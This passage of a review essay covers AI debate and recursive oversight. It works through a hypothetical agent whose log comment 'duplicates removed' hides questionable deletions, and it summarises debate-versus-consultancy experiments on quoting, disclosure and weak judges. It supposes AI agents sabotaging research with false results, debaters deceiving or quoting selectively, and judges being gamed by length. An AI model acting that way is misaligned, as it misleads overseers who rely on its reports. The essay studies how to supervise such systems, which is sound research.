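# Shared evidence and the independence of the judge in AI debate and recursive oversight

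## How debate works and what the judge has to go on

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers then use the verdict to train the systems or to check their output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of how a limited supervisor can give accurate feedback to a more capable system.

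People can supervise some tasks by showing a system what to do. They cannot do others themselves but can recognise success when they see it, as with a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, a person may read an answer and its explanation and miss the flaw, so that human ratings reward the wrong thing. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how this problem could arise inside an AI company. A research agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a sealed data centre and returns something like a research paper, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. If the agent reported false results to sabotage the research, a reader of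 the paper might never notice.

In a smaller case of the same kind, an AI agent receives survey records on 3,000 people, some of whom took a training course, and reports that the course raised their earnings. A log file contains every command the agent issued, each command's output, and the comments the agent wrote as it worked. One command deleted 212 records because each shared a surname and year of birth with an earlier record. The agent's comment beside it reads "duplicates removed". Two models, Alice and Bob, debate the analysis. Alice defends it, while Bob objects that many of the 212 records belonged to different people from the earlier records they matched, and that the result depends on leaving them out. Both can read the whole log, so it is shared evidence, meaning material that both debaters can inspect, whether or not the judge can see all of it.

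The case is invented but plausible. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also use an AI agent doing quantitative social science as their main example, because such work involves many separate decisions with several plausible choices each, as well as unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising. A finished paper can hide which choices were made and whether the rules were followed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that auditors looking for four kinds of flaw in AI-run research did little better than chance with the paper alone, and significantly better on all four when they also had the logs and code. But a judge given the logs may still be unable to make sense of them, because, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*,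 such logs are long and there is no standard way to analyse them.

### One debate, step by step

A debate opens with a question that both debaters see, and each debater then states an answer. Here the question is whether the agent's analysis is correct. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their answers freely and may give the same one, so nobody has to lie. Some later experiments assign opposite answers, which forces one debater to defend a false answer.

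They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bob claims that the command deleted real people. Alice replies that the deleted records matched earlier ones on both surname and year of birth. Bob answers that strangers often match on both, and points to rows 418 and 1,903 in the log, where the given names differ. The dispute about the whole analysis has now narrowed to a question about two rows. A recursive debate stops at a small claim like this, called a leaf claim, which the judge settles directly.

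A debate should end when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Bali seems better than Alaska until one debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The other debater then mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks, which makes Bali possible again. A judge who ended the debate on first feeling sure would have ended it too early.

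The judge now reads the exchange and names a winner. "AI Safety via Debate" suggests a plain instruction: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge sees only one path through all the arguments the debaters could have made, and treats its outcome as evidence about the rest. This is reasonable only if both debaters picked their best arguments. If Bob had overlooked the two rows, the judge could not have known that a better objection existed.

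Finally, the verdict becomes a reward. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains what the other loses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant of this game to train a model on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution, then criticises it in a separate role, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Over many rounds, training strengthens whatever wins votes. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

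Debate therefore depends on whether honest play wins votes. Irving and colleagues bet that it does because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another, although results from complexity theory suggest that a limited judge could in principle settle questions far harder than it could answer alone. In their test, two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that the programs revealed one at a time. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program chose the pixels, the figure rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it did not. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one. Irving and colleagues hold that debate works only if whatever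 the debaters reveal from the evidence is genuine, which for Alice and Bob means that neither can alter the log.

### Consultancy and recursive oversight

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the same judge. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison, with a consultant that defends the wrong answer half the time. Their human judges, who saw only quoted passages of a story, were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultancy is also closer to ordinary life than debate is, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. But a consultant assigned the wrong answer is a rather weak competitor, so the comparison may make debate look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako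 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it actually reached.

Recursive oversight is the wider family of methods that split a hard question into easier ones, or that use AI systems already under supervision to help supervise the next ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes one such method, iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round.

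*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling. People use their feedback to train an agent on a task they can assess, and this agent then helps them assess a more capable agent on a harder task. For instance, a person rewarding an agent that writes research papers would have another agent's help in reviewing the experiments.

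Debate can be recursive too. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, Bob picks one to contest, and the two repeat this until a person judges the last one. As Christiano and colleagues note, the judge's subanswers in amplification come from separate copies of the model, whereas in a debate they come from a debater rewarded in training for defending a particular answer to the main question. The copies have no side to defend, but they can still be wrong. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow into larger mistakes in the next.

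### What a verdict can rest on

Suppose the judge decides for Bob. The decision can rest on source material, as when the judge looks at rows 418 and 1,903 and sees two different given names. It can rest on the debaters' arguments, such as Bob's point that a shared surname and year of birth do not prove identity, which the judge can assess without trusting Bob. It can rest on testimony, a statement that the judge accepts because of who made it, without checking its content. For example, Bob may say that he has gone through all 212 records and found 140 different people, and the judge may take his word for it. Finally, the decision can rest on the judge's own knowledge or checks. The judge may know how common the surnames are, or may rerun the command.

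In practice, source material and testimony come mixed together. A line quoted from the log is source material, but a debater's assurance that nothing later in the log changes its meaning is testimony, unless the judge can read the later lines too. Testimony has some backing in a debate that it lacks in a consultancy, because the opponent could have challenged it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which each debater may reveal one pixel of a hidden picture. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his reveal to refute her, he in effect admits that she is right. The strength of this evidence depends on whether Bob would have noticed an error. Bob is often the same model as Alice with a different prompt, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, and he will not object to a mistake that they both make.

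Whether a speech works as argument or as testimony also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems and found that adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings. In the other two, the judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as a report to summarise. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges' behaviour or the critics' weakness explains the lack of improvement. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

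Judges bring their own knowledge to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people what they believed before showing them a debate, and did not tell the debaters what those beliefs were. The participants' answers became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. So a judge can base a verdict on a prior belief, and a debate may have to overcome that belief.

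### Three senses of an independent judge

It is tempting to say that the judge's own contribution is what makes a verdict independent of the debaters. The word covers three different properties, however:

- Independence of influence: the debaters did not produce the judgement.
- Statistical independence: the judge's errors are not correlated with the debaters' errors. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce.
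- Independence of argument: the judgement does not presuppose the disputed claim.

A judge can have independence of influence without statistical independence. Suppose the judge is a model from the same developer as Alice and Bob, and it writes its verdict on the log before either of them speaks, so the debaters cannot have influenced it. Suppose also that all three models wrongly believe that the averaging function in the agent's code skips blank entries, when it actually counts them as zeros. Neither debater raises the error, and the judge does not notice it.

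Suppose the judge is instead a human statistician who knows how the function works and also reads the log alone. She sees the comment "duplicates removed" and concludes that the 212 records were duplicates. No debater swayed her, and she does not share the models' blind spot. But she still lacks independence of argument, because the comment is only the agent's own statement that the deletion was right, which Bob denies.

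A judge can also be misled by evidence that can be checked independently. The judge can compare the two rows that Bob pointed out, and see different given names, without assuming anything about the deletion. But Bob chose the rows. If the other 211 deletions were sound, he has shown the judge something true but given a false impression of the deletions as a whole. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an oversight procedure can verify the right proposition while steering how the judge interprets the evidence.

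The properties also need different safeguards. Never retraining a judge does not necessarily protect it from influence. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge model fixed throughout, but in early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Nor does adding more judges make their errors statistically independent. For a panel of K judges, each wrong with probability ε and with an average correlation ρ between their errors, *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the panel's error as ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K. Three judges therefore cut the variance to a third if ρ is zero, but do not reduce it at all if ρ is one. The best three-model panel in that study reached 89.61% accuracy, 0.06 percentage points above its best single judge, since the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. That result concerns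 correlation among judges, but the same reasoning applies between a judge and the debaters, so a verdict adds little protection against errors that all of them make.

This leaves three questions about Alice, Bob and their judge. When may the judge rely on a log that both debaters can also inspect and select from? If the debaters keep citing the same line of the log, does the repetition add support for the disputed claim, or does it beg the question by relying on a premise that one could accept only by already accepting that claim? And can the judge's own assessment be an independent basis for the verdict if the judge formed it partly from what the debaters chose to show?

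## Evidence the judge sees only through the debaters' quotations

The log that Alice and Bob argue over could run to thousands of lines, and the judge may not have time to read it. One solution is to make the log a hidden source, meaning shared evidence that both debaters can read but the judge sees only in the passages they quote. Irving and colleagues proposed this for any question that comes with more material than a person can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the whole internet.

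Another reason researchers have hidden the source is that testing debate requires debaters who are more capable than the judge, and in 2018 AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks. Withholding a text from the judge solves this problem easily, because debaters who have read it know more about it than the judge does. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The best-known early results on debate come from experiments of this kind, so how far they apply to Alice and Bob depends on how much difference that replacement makes.

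### What a verified quote settles

A hidden source is useful only if the judge can tell real quotations from invented ones. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the software highlighted any words that a debater had copied exactly from the story and listed them for the judge in story order. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a similar tool for AI debaters. The debater marks a passage as a quotation, and the software searches the story for an exact match. If it finds one, it labels the passage for the judge as a verified quote; otherwise, it labels the passage as unverified.

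Khan and colleagues doubt that debate could work without some way to verify quotes. A debater with the wrong answer "could simply create an alternative narrative" in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell which version was real. They tested this by showing AI judges debates that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues had told the judges to trust only verified quotes, but the judges still sometimes believed unverified ones.

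Verifying a quote shows the judge that the words are in the source, but not what the debater left out. Alice could quote twenty deleted records whose given names matched those of the earlier records, and leave out rows 418 and 1,903.

An accurate quotation can also leave out important context. Suppose the log shows, much further down, that the agent restored the 212 records, reran the analysis and got almost the same result. Bob could quote the deletion word for word and never mention the second run.

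Meaning is the hardest of the three to check. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange about a story in which an alien ship has captured some people. The ship begs them not to hurt themselves, because its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. Asked what the ship mainly cares about, one writer answered that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the other said to bounty hunters. Both quoted the same plea. The second writer argued that masters who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters.

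The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, but no quotation can prove it, because that would take the whole text. The judge has only the debater's word for it and the opponent's failure to quote a line that refutes it.

### The argument from disclosure

An opponent who can read the source can quote whatever the other side left out. If Alice shows only twenty good deletions, Bob can show two bad ones, and if Bob hides the second run, Alice can quote it. A consultancy has no opponent, and Khan and colleagues note that when the consultant produces no contrary passage, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

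Courts in Britain and the United States rely on the same idea, giving each side an advocate so that the best evidence for both sides reaches whoever decides. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined the idea formally in their economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which considers a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold what they know but cannot lie about what they disclose, because the decision-maker can verify it.

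A shrewd enough decision-maker may not need to hear two sides. If a car dealer leaves the fuel consumption out of an advertisement, a buyer who knows that the dealer has the figure will assume the worst. Dealers with good figures therefore publish them. Dealers with middling figures then have to publish too, or buyers will assume their cars are the worst on the market, and the same reasoning applies in turn to dealers with worse figures. But this works only if the buyer knows that the figure exists and whether the dealer would want it to be high or low. A judge who has never seen the log does not know that it contains a second run, and so cannot conclude anything when nobody mentions one.

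Two debaters with opposed interests make up for much of that ignorance. Suppose the judge would rule for Bob after reading the whole log. Then Bob can win by showing everything relevant, whatever Alice chooses to show. If the full log would favor Alice instead, she can do the same. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the judge reaches the verdict that the full log would support, without knowing in advance what is in it and without having to be suspicious of what the debaters leave out.

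The argument depends on three conditions. First, the judge must be able to verify what the parties disclose, which the quote tools make possible. Second, the parties' interests must be opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker unless the interests conflict strongly enough. If Alice and Bob both wanted to conceal a fault they share, neither would quote the line that reveals it, even though quoting it would win one of them the debate. Third, both parties must have the evidence, since Bob cannot disclose what he does not know.

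Sometimes only one debater knows a relevant fact. Suppose the original survey file, which is not part of the log, contains identity numbers that would settle whether the 212 records were duplicates. Suppose also that there are 100 such disputes, and that the deletion was sound in 60 and unsound in 40. Alice has the file in half of the sound cases and half of the unsound ones, and Bob never has it. Alice shows the file in the 30 cases where it supports her and doesn't mention it in the other 70.

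A judge who ignores Alice's silence will always rule for her, since most deletions are sound, and will be wrong in the 40 unsound cases. A judge who knows how often she has the file can do better by ruling against her whenever she is silent, because 40 of the 70 silent cases are unsound, but will still be wrong in the other 30. If Bob has the file whenever Alice does, he produces it in 20 of the unsound cases, and even a judge who ignores Alice's silence is wrong only in the 20 unsound cases where neither debater has it. In this example, giving Bob access prevents more errors than making the judge suspicious.

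Michael and colleagues list complaints that the two sides in real trials have unequal access to evidence. In American criminal cases, the prosecution has better access to the crime scene and to forensic laboratories, and either side's lawyers may withhold evidence to surprise their opponents. Two copies of one model reading the same log have equal access to it, though both may overlook the same line.

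The disclosure argument lets Bob show everything relevant, but a debate gives him only a few hundred characters per turn. Debate therefore also requires that Bob be able to win with a short excerpt, whatever his opponent quotes in return. Experiments are needed to find out whether such excerpts usually exist and whether debaters find them.

### The experiments, 2018 to 2024

In an early test with machines, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal pixels of a hidden handwritten digit to a judge. In the version with four pixels instead of six, the judge named 48.2% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 85.2% of games against a liar that had committed itself to a false digit, and 59.7% against one that had not. Some lies succeeded more often than others, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues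 suspect this was because the programs could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so the honest program could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have been white. The defender of the right answer in the alien story had the same problem with the missing bounty hunters.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested written arguments with human judges. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words, and to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Each argument came with up to three passages from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They had either the story alone, the story and the selected passages, or the story, the passages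 and the arguments. The passages made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

The writers had worked separately, so none of them had pointed out another's mistakes. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues had other writers rebut the existing arguments. They gave 16 judges, selected for their performance in a pilot, up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the selected passages, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that the arguments helped.

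Both studies let judges skim the story themselves, so the judges had less need of the debaters. Michael and colleagues showed their judges only the debaters' speeches, which could run to 750 characters per turn with at most 250 characters of quotation. The judges had no time limit. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. As the previous section reported, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

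The debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or slightly under 1,000 characters out of 27,700, so a short excerpt was usually enough for these stories. Human consultants revealed more, 5.8%, and their judges did worse. Debate's advantage therefore cannot come from the amount of genuine text that judges saw. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges trusted a debater's claims when the opponent did not refute them, whereas a consultant had to quote more to be believed.

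Michael and colleagues found a benefit where Parrish and colleagues did not. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge question the debaters, and let debates last as long as the judge wished. Any of these changes might account for the difference. The comparison with consultancy is also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added that condition several months after they began collecting debates.

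The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

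Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters the following year. They had GPT-4-Turbo draft 16 speeches for each turn and a second model choose the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Those large gaps are measured against a judge who is guessing. Any relevant passage, whoever supplied it, would probably help a judge who knows nothing about a story do better than 48%. Consultancy is a fairer comparison. Human judges scored 78% with it, ten points below debate, while AI judges scored only 54%. The AI judges' low score may reflect their gullibility more than the weakness of consultancy, since they agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to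 Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

As Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, debaters improved more when defending right answers than when defending wrong ones, so judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result fits the disclosure argument, in which a skilled advocate for the right answer finds the decisive passage. It may also be partly due to the models' training in honesty, since they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The researchers chose plausible wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to reduce these concessions, but they leave open whether debate would work with models that deceive willingly.

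Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not see. Training rewarded speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Even so, the judge became four percentage points more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt by another researcher to train debaters had produced no significant gain. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had before training. Models trained as consultants seemed instead to introduce less new evidence. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

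The same study took the advantage of debate apart by testing three kinds of consultancy:

- Single consultancy is the ordinary kind, and judges were right 68% of the time.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses one consultant for each answer separately and the researchers average the two results. Accuracy rose to 72%.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants side by side, although neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. Accuracy rose to 75%.

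Full debate reached 77%, nine points above single consultancy. Seven of those points remained when neither side could answer the other. The other two may come from rebuttal, or from the debaters having trained against an opponent when the consultants had not.

This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on debaters exposing each other's lies. It fits better with the disclosure argument, which requires only that each side present the evidence in its favour. Still, the debaters were small models that may have been bad at rebuttal, and they spoke only twice. A debater who has never seen the opponent's quotations can supply the evidence they leave out only by luck or foresight. Seeing the opponent's speech might matter more against a debater who quotes selectively with more care.

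### How often the right quote never appeared

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reviewed the debates and consultancies that their human judges got wrong, and recorded one or more causes for each. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer failed to present an important passage or chose quotes badly. Multiplying the share of errors with these causes by the overall error rate gives a rough estimate of how often judges went wrong without the evidence they needed.

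| Study and protocol | Wrong verdicts | Share of wrong verdicts with this cause | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 16% | 46% | about 7% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 26% | 52% | about 14% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 67% | about 8% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 74% | about 16% |

The two studies agree closely, although one used human debaters and the other used AI debaters. Having an opponent roughly halved the rate of these failures. The figures for consultancy understate the danger, because about half of the consultants were defending the right answer and had no decisive passage to hide. Among those defending the wrong answer, the rate was about 27% in the first study and 33% in the second.

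These numbers are approximate. Michael and colleagues had about 25 wrong verdicts to classify for each protocol, and deciding that a debater should have used a different passage takes judgement. The rates also leave out cases where the judge never saw the key passage but guessed correctly.

In a consultancy the consultant is hiding the passage, so more skilful consultants should make things worse, whereas in a debate the debaters have overlooked it, so more skilful debaters should find it more often. Michael and colleagues are optimistic about debate for this reason, though they grant that the dishonest debater would become more skilful too. In Alice and Bob's case, the optimism depends on more skilful debaters finding the lines that both of them now miss.

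Better retrieval would not prevent every wrong verdict. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in the debates of Michael and colleagues, the honest debater made a clear argument that the judge failed to take in. Khan and colleagues attributed a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their debates to similar inattention. In their assessment, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the wrong verdicts and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

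### Finding evidence and understanding it

These experiments are fairly good evidence that opposed debaters can find the relevant passages in a text and show them to a judge who has not read it. They are much weaker evidence on whether debate helps a judge who already has the text. Khan and colleagues' AI judges scored 92.5% when they could read the whole story and 48% when they could read none of it, so their main handicap was the missing text. Debate raised the score to 76%, closing about 60% of the gap. The debaters could have produced that gain by quoting the story, without explaining anything the judge could not have understood alone.

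The judge in the case of Alice and Bob might have that difficulty. A judge cannot tell from rows 418 and 1,903 whether deleting records like these could have produced the rise in earnings, and might not be able to tell from the rest of the log either. Of the studies described here, those by Parrish and colleagues come closest to this situation, because their judges had the story and the selected passages, and adding arguments did not help. But the judges had limited time, and a short story takes little expertise to understand. The result is a reason for caution about debate in harder cases, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in them.

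The stories were also convenient because they were fiction, so judges seldom began with an opinion, and because they were short and their questions had answers that careful readers agreed on. Michael and colleagues point out that some expertise comes from many examples and may not reduce to a few quotable lines. A statistician might distrust the deletion because, in her experience, surveys like this one rarely contain 212 true duplicates. She could be right without being able to quote anything. Khan and colleagues raise the same problem for knowledge that models absorbed in training, which no quote tool can verify.

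*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes that accuracy is also a coarse measure of what a judge has learned, because different selections of true evidence can lead to the same correct verdict. Accuracy results from experiments with hidden sources may also not carry over to other tasks. Arnesen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that one team found similar benefits in reading comprehension but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task.

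## Evidence that the judge and the debaters can all read

Now suppose the judge has the whole log and time to read it. Neither debater can hide the second run, and the judge can check any line directly. It is less obvious what Alice and Bob can still contribute.

Debaters can save the judge from searching. Finding two wrongly deleted people among 3,000 records takes a long time and some idea of what to look for, but comparing the given names in rows 418 and 1,903 takes seconds. Bob can also propose a check the judge might not have thought of, such as rerunning the analysis with the 212 records put back. The judge already has the evidence and can see the result without trusting Bob.

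Letting the judge read all the evidence is a harder test for debate than hiding the source, because the judge may do well alone, and the debaters have to improve on that.

### Checking a speech or believing it

When Bob says that the names in the two rows differ, the judge can treat this as a claim to check and compare the names in the log. The judge can also treat it as testimony, reasoning that Bob has read the log closely and is probably right. The verdict may be the same either way, but in the second case the judge is relying on Bob instead of the log.

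Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that a speaker's identity should count in some situations but not others. If a judge can inspect a claim directly, it doesn't matter who made it. If the judge cannot, then who made the claim and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence. Bob's claim about two rows is easy to inspect. His claim to have found 140 different people among the 212 deleted records is harder to inspect, because the judge could repeat the work but might not have the patience.

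How much the judge can learn from Bob's objection also depends on the rules of the debate. If Bob gains only when Alice loses, he will object whether or not her analysis is sound, so the judge learns nothing merely from the fact that he objects. If he is free to agree with her, his objection is informative because he would have accepted most sound analyses. Such a critic, if usually right, can improve the verdicts of a judge who never checks anything, so better verdicts alone do not show that a judge has been checking.

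AI judges do not reliably assess an argument independently of who makes it. Loi reports an experiment in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments attributed to different organisations. One model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same national-security argument an average of 0.359 out of 1 when the label named CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it named the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the same two labels made almost no difference. Loi suggests that doubts about whether an organisation would really make an argument affected the rating of the argument itself. The experiment involved no debates, but a judge with this bias could misjudge an objection because of who raised it, even when the judge can read the evidence.

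### Weak judges and strong debaters in 2024

Most early tests of debate between language models used one reading-comprehension task in which the judge could not read the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others had no article, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The ninth asked about images that the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B).

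Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But half of the consultants were assigned a wrong answer to defend, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma. Giving the judge the article helped more, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. This is a good reason to give Alice and Bob's judge the log if the judge can read it.

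Debate's advantage over a judge working alone mostly disappeared when the judge could read everything the debaters could. On the five text tasks without an article, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate, though the difference was barely statistically significant, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all.

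Debate made judges better at noticing wrong answers that the AI had chosen for itself. Judges usually accepted such answers from a lone consultant, but were much more likely to reject them when an opponent argued against them. They also rejected more right answers under debate. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts may still be better off with debate, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

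Kenton and colleagues also had the judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, which made no difference or made the verdicts worse. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges followed their own poor reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge who checks badly can do worse than one who believes a well-informed debater. The results may also have been weak because developers had tuned these models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

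### One critic and five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others when the judges can read everything the debaters can. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. A model wrote a solution. The same model, prompted as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. After two more rounds of speeches, a weaker model, acting as the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

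The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, the judge is 60% accurate but has caught no errors. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the solutions called correct that really are, with recall, the share of the correct solutions that the judge called correct:

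F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For correct solutions, the judge who accepts everything has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The F1 for incorrect solutions is zero, because the judge never identified one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.375.

A critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points over consultancy for the larger pair of Qwen models on programming, and by 14.0 and 15.7 points for the Gemini and Claude Opus pairs on ARC-AGI-2. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, both on programming, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they could have missed an effect of up to about 3 to 5 points in these two pairings, but not one as large as the gains in the others.

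Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. The critic could give judges something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail or a grid that the proposed rule did not fit. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it often rejected correct answers to puzzles that it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 percentage points.

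Elasky and colleagues propose that two conditions must hold for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must verify what the critic says. It is not enough that checking is easier than solving. Every debater model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate did not help in two pairings, where the critic was no better at checking than the judge.

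To find out whether judges worked through the problems themselves, the researchers reviewed between 51 and 89 transcripts for each pairing and format, counting only correct verdicts. The judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen3-4B did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When these two judges saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, their rates fell to 16% and 25% respectively.

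The study has five pairings, and both conditions fail together in two of them, so it cannot show that either condition matters by itself. The models that checked were also generally the more capable ones. However, Elasky and colleagues reran the programming verdicts of the larger Qwen pair with a judge as strong as the debaters. The judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with a consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with a debate. The critic added less because the new judge could find more of the errors alone, as the explanation predicts.

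A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. Adding a second consultant that defended its own solution did not bring a comparable gain in either of the two programming pairings where the researchers tried it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added three pairings on mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in all eight pairings.

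| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
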